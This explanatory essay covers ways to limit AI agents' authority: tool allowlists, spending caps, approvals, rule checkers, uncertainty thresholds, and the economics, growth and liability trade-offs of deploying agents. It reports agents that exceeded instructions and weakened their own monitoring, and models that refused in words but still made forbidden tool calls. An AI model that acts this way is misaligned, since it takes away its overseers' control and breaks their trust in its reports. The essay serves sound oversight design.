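*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) adds that a safety case must define the model, the software around it, its tools and its working environment, and that the developer must keep the case up to date. By that standard, a shop that lets its AI adviser start paying small refunds has a new system and needs to revise the case. Revising it would force someone to notice the gradual change from adviser to agent.

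### Five ways to limit authority

#### Permitted actions

An agent with no tool for closing accounts can't close one, however badly it misreads a request. Telling the model not to close accounts is much weaker protection. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six models and found cases where a model refused a request in words but made the forbidden tool call anyway. Even when the instructions stressed safety, this happened 219 times, almost half in legal scenarios. Newer models may do better, but a deployer that removes the tool doesn't have to rely on that.

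Robots also need physical limits. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026) describes deployments where robots move slowly, stay within set areas and work under human supervision, because general models lack the safety assurances of conventional controllers.

People write lists of permitted actions with expected cases in mind. If the shop's agent can refund only to a card, it can't finish an estate return when the bank has closed the card. The shop could add cheques to the list, then bank transfers, then payments to a solicitor. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this problem in software development, where isolating an agent's tools is safe but takes a lot of maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability. The deployer ends up patching the agent's permissions instead of the model. Granting full access to customer accounts is tempting because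 it would end that work at once.

#### Spending limits

A spending limit, such as the $200 refund cap suggested earlier, should cover totals as well as single payments. Otherwise, an agent could issue a $600 refund as three $200 payments.

Suppose 5,000 unusual requests a year call for refunds between $200 and $500, and having a person approve each one costs $2. Raising the agent's refund limit from $200 to $500 saves $10,000 a year. But if customers discover a false story that the agent accepts, and 1,000 of them use it before anyone notices, the shop's maximum loss rises from $200,000 to $500,000. The saving appears in every month's accounts, while the larger loss may never happen, so a manager will probably give the saving too much weight.

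#### Approval for irreversible steps

A person who must approve each irreversible step can stop an agent from deleting the only copy of a record or sending money that the shop can't recover. This need not take much time. Cosmic, a software company, reports Anthropic research in which only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, which would mean eight approvals per 1,000 actions. About half the activity was software engineering, where people can often undo a change, so a shop that sends payments and messages would probably need more approvals.

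Asking people to approve every action works badly because they stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, but the software company Hyrax describes a test in which people stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier stopped 89%.

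People review whole plans more carefully than individual steps. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A shop could therefore ask an employee to approve one plan for an estate return instead of a dozen separate steps, and then ask again only before sending the money.

Rare cases are the slowest to approve, because the approver has to understand an unfamiliar situation. Deployers also have a commercial reason to drop approvals. Anthropic says that among business customers who adopted automatic approval, the people who use it complete about 25% more code changes. Some of that difference may arise because keener users are more likely to turn it on.

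#### Independent rule checks

A rule check is separate software that compares each proposed action with written rules and blocks violations, much as Waymo's validation layer can reject a path. The result doesn't depend on how the model reached its decision or how persuasive its explanation is.

Such checks can be very reliable for what their rules cover. *MAGS* (2026) presents a system that translates an agent's output into formal logic and proves that it meets stated safety conditions. The system produced proofs for all 220 tasks, which covered programs for graphics chips, robot control and command-line work. Results from separate safety tests matched every proof in the first two settings but conflicted with some in command-line work, because the formal rules left out some of what the tests checked.

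In a rare case, a fixed rule may allow a harmful action that nobody thought to forbid, or it may block a sensible one, as when the simulated shop's policy prevented an identical replacement for a broken chair. Deployers may therefore want to replace fixed rules with a second AI model that can use judgement. Cursor, which makes programming software, uses a classifier this way and says that only about 7% of chats in the mode that uses it are interrupted.

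As with Waymo's planner and validation layer, a second model helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Shared mistakes seem especially likely in unusual situations, where both models have little relevant data.

#### Refusal when uncertain

A system that hands cases it isn't sure about to staff avoids confident mistakes, including some that no rule covers. If staff review costs $6 per case and an error costs $300, the system should act alone only when its chance of being wrong is below 2% (6/300). Many rare cases won't meet that standard, so a deployer that buys a general model to handle rare cases will still pay staff to handle many of them.

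The system also has to estimate its own uncertainty well. If it puts the chance of error at 1% when the true figure is 5%, the shop takes on an average loss of $15 to save $6. The shop has an incentive to lower the standard, because the resolution rate rises the same day while the extra errors may take months to surface. A vendor that charges per resolution has the same incentive.

All five limits work only if the agent cannot alter them. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed cases in which its agents had exceeded their instructions, sometimes by weakening the software that monitored them (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026; ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). A deployer should therefore run its limits on systems that the agent has no credentials to change.

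### When work costs too much to check

Limits on authority matter most when nobody can afford to check an agent's work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI will make this situation common. In their model, a company automates a task when the cost of doing so is below the wage *w*. Checking the result costs

*c*_H = *w* × *t* / *S*,

where *t* is the time before anyone can tell whether the work was right, and *S* is the checker's experience. People check only if *c*_H is below a budget *B*, the most they are willing to pay for verification.

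A shop learns of a wrong refund within days, when the customer complains, but someone who gets bad pension advice may not find out for 20 years. In Catalini and colleagues' model, the advice costs about 1,000 times as much to verify as a refund whose result is known in a week, because whoever approves it remains responsible throughout the wait. If an AI system can produce the advice for almost nothing, the task falls into what they call the "runaway risk zone", where work is cheap to automate and too expensive to verify.

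Companies may deploy agents there anyway, because they save money immediately and other people bear much of the harm. Catalini and colleagues measure the harm as

*X* = (1 − τ)(1 − *s*)*L*,

where *L* is the amount of work agents do, *s* is the share that people can verify, and τ is how well the agents' aims match what people want. Suppose agents do 100,000 jobs, staff can check 60,000 of them, and 5% of the jobs go against what the customer wanted. About 2,000 bad jobs get past the staff. If the agents do 200,000 jobs and the company hires no more checkers, the number rises to 7,000. Doubling the work makes the problem three and a half times as large.

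The supply of people who can check AI's work well may also shrink. Catalini and colleagues argue that junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, so automating their jobs leaves fewer experts later. Bauer worries about skills fading, and this argument extends that worry to people who never acquire them. Catalini and colleagues think simulated practice could help, as it does for Waymo's remote agents. They also warn that AI checkers may share the blind spots of the AI they check.

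The paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate how much real work falls into the risky zone. Its formula makes delay very expensive, but a pension provider could find most bad advice without waiting 20 years by having an expert review a sample now against known principles. Catalini and colleagues accept that companies will use samples, and that some results, such as mathematical proofs, are much easier to check than to produce.

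The argument is more convincing for rare cases than for common ones. A company that handles 100,000 similar refunds can estimate the error rate by checking 1,000 of them. It can't do that for a request it has seen only once, and an expert who checks that request has little experience to draw on. A general model is valuable because it can attempt such requests, so deployers may end up using it for work that nobody can check easily.

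A spending limit can make up for missing checks on refunds, but not on pension advice, because the harm there comes from what the customer does after reading the advice.

### How much growth depends on agents

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2025), compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI makes people more productive but never works independently. In "Agent World", AI agents can replace workers and researchers, and can multiply as computing gets cheaper. Across 1,000 simulations with different assumptions, Agent World grew an average of 3.8 percentage points per year faster than Tool World.

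| | Average yearly growth | Median yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| No new AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

Agent World's output in 2045 is about 3.6 times Tool World's on average, but a few simulations with explosive growth pull up that average. At the median growth rates, Agent World's output would be only about 65% larger.

Much of the gap follows from how Sytsma defines the two worlds. The number of people limits growth in Tool World, and Agent World removes that limit. A tool can raise a researcher's output by at most 90%, while an agent can do the work of up to 20 researchers. Sytsma also assumes that agents can substitute perfectly for human workers, and acknowledges that growth would be lower if agents and workers depended on each other. The fastest growth occurs when agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce. The result is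 therefore weak evidence of what a shop would lose by having its refund agent ask for approval.

Sytsma also assumes that developers have solved the safety problems, and presents the result as an upper bound on the gains. To help weigh those gains against the risks, Sytsma calculates that Tool World would need extra value worth 10% to 23% of its total output through 2045 to be equally attractive, after discounting later years by 8% a year. That equals 1.2 to 2.8 times one year's GDP. The amount is small compared with the gap in 2045 because most of the extra growth comes late.

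The same figures can show how much risk would cancel the gain. Suppose agents bring a probability *p* of a disaster that halves the value of Agent World's output over the whole period. With Sytsma's measure of welfare, the two worlds are equally attractive when

*p* = ((1 + *b*)^(γ−1) − 1) / (2^(γ−1) − 1),

where *b* is the extra value Tool World needs and γ is how strongly the planner dislikes risk.

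| Dislike of risk (γ) | Extra value Tool World needs (*b*) | Chance of disaster that cancels the gain (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 18% |
| 5 | 14% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.3% |

A moderately cautious planner would accept a substantial risk for the extra growth, while a very cautious one would accept almost none. Both would accept less risk if they also counted deaths or losses after 2045. Counting gains after 2045 would lead them to accept more, and Sytsma notes that those gains could be much larger.

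Solving the safety problems might also reduce the growth. The model assumes that agents can multiply without more people to supervise them. If safety required one person for every ten agents, the number of agents could grow only as fast as the number of supervisors, and the supply of people would again limit growth. The 3.8 points therefore depend on agents being safe and needing hardly any human time to stay safe.

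### Proposals to keep AI narrow or non-agentic

Some researchers would rather not build powerful general agents at all. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to account for its observations, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Because the system would weigh several theories, it should be less confident when they disagree.

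A Scientist AI could advise people or check an agent's actions. Before the agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and other software would block the action if that probability was too high. The Scientist AI might be a better checker than a second agent because it would have no goal of its own to protect. But it would be least certain about unusual situations, so a strict threshold would block more actions in rare cases than in common ones.

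In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre worries about systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He wants governments to prevent the most powerful of these, partly by capping the computing power that developers can use. Systems with only one or two of the three properties would face lighter rules. His proposal would still allow a brilliant adviser with no autonomy, or a self-driving car that can only drive. Like Drexler's services, it would leave companies with many ways to handle rare cases.

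The usual reply is that competition would defeat such restraint. Branwen argues that agents will outperform tools, so the companies and countries that use them will pull ahead. A deployer can also easily turn an adviser into an agent by writing software that carries out its suggestions and reports the results back to it. A company that promised to use only advisers would have to trust its rivals not to do this.

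The reply is strongest where speed decides who wins, as in securities trading or war. Unusual refunds can mostly wait for a person, and in the earlier example a full agent could save at most $3 more per case than an adviser. Salesforce's customers wanted more scripted steps after trying freer agents. Competition may push companies towards agents in some kinds of work and have little effect in others.

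It also matters whether the restraint is voluntary. Rivals can undercut a shop that gives up a saving of $3 per case on its own, but none gains an advantage if the law requires every shop to give it up. National laws don't apply in other countries, though, and Sytsma's model has only one economy, so it can't show what happens when one country restricts agents and another doesn't. A country that gave up several points of growth a year would be under much more pressure than a shop that gave up $3 per case.

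### How the law changes the deployer's sums

Catalini and colleagues argue that companies will check too little whenever they pay for only part of the harm they cause. The lender from the earlier example shows why. It pays $60 to review a loan and a bad approval costs $30,000, so reviews are worthwhile if more than 0.2% of approvals are bad. If the lender bears only a fraction θ of the loss *L*, it will pay for a review costing *h* only when the error rate is above

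*h* / (θ*L*).

If θ is a tenth, that threshold rises to 2%. Suppose the system approves 10,000 loans and gets 1% of them wrong. Reviewing every loan would cost $600,000 and prevent $3 million in losses, if the reviewers catch every error. But the lender would bear only $300,000 of those losses, so it saves money by skipping the reviews, and others bear the remaining $2.7 million.

Full liability would make the reviews worthwhile for the lender. It would also reward limits on authority, since they reduce the most the lender could have to pay. But a company can't pay out more than it has, so a firm with $1 million in assets has little more financial reason to prevent a $100 million disaster than a $1 million one. Compulsory insurance helps because the insurer has to cover the larger loss and can charge less for an agent with strict limits. But insurers need records of past failures to set a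 fair price, and those records may be scarce for rare cases.

Liability can also lead a deployer to choose the less accurate option if it treats people and machines differently. For example, a company that pays for its agent's errors but not for its staff's may keep using staff even if they make more mistakes than the agent.

Licensing adds a fixed cost, and a regulator can withdraw permission, as California did on freeways. A licence for a defined operating domain also gives a company a reason to keep that domain small. Suppose a licence to run an agent costs $500,000 a year and an adviser needs none. A company with 100,000 rare cases a year would pay $5 per case for the licence, more than the $3 an agent could save over an adviser, so it would choose the adviser. A vendor that held one licence for 100 such companies would pay only 5 cents per case. Licensing could therefore keep small deployers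 from running their own agents while shifting business to a few large suppliers.

Oversight rules, which require a person to approve certain decisions, put the same cost on every competitor. That removes much of the pressure to drop approvals, but a company could still comply by paying someone to approve everything without reading it, and the test of dangerous commands suggests that person would catch little. A regulator could instead have known errors planted in the queue and require reviewers to find a set share of them. With 100 planted errors, it could usually tell a team that catches 90% from one that catches 70%. To find the required share, reviewers would need more time per case, especially for unusual ones, and the company would have to pay for that time.
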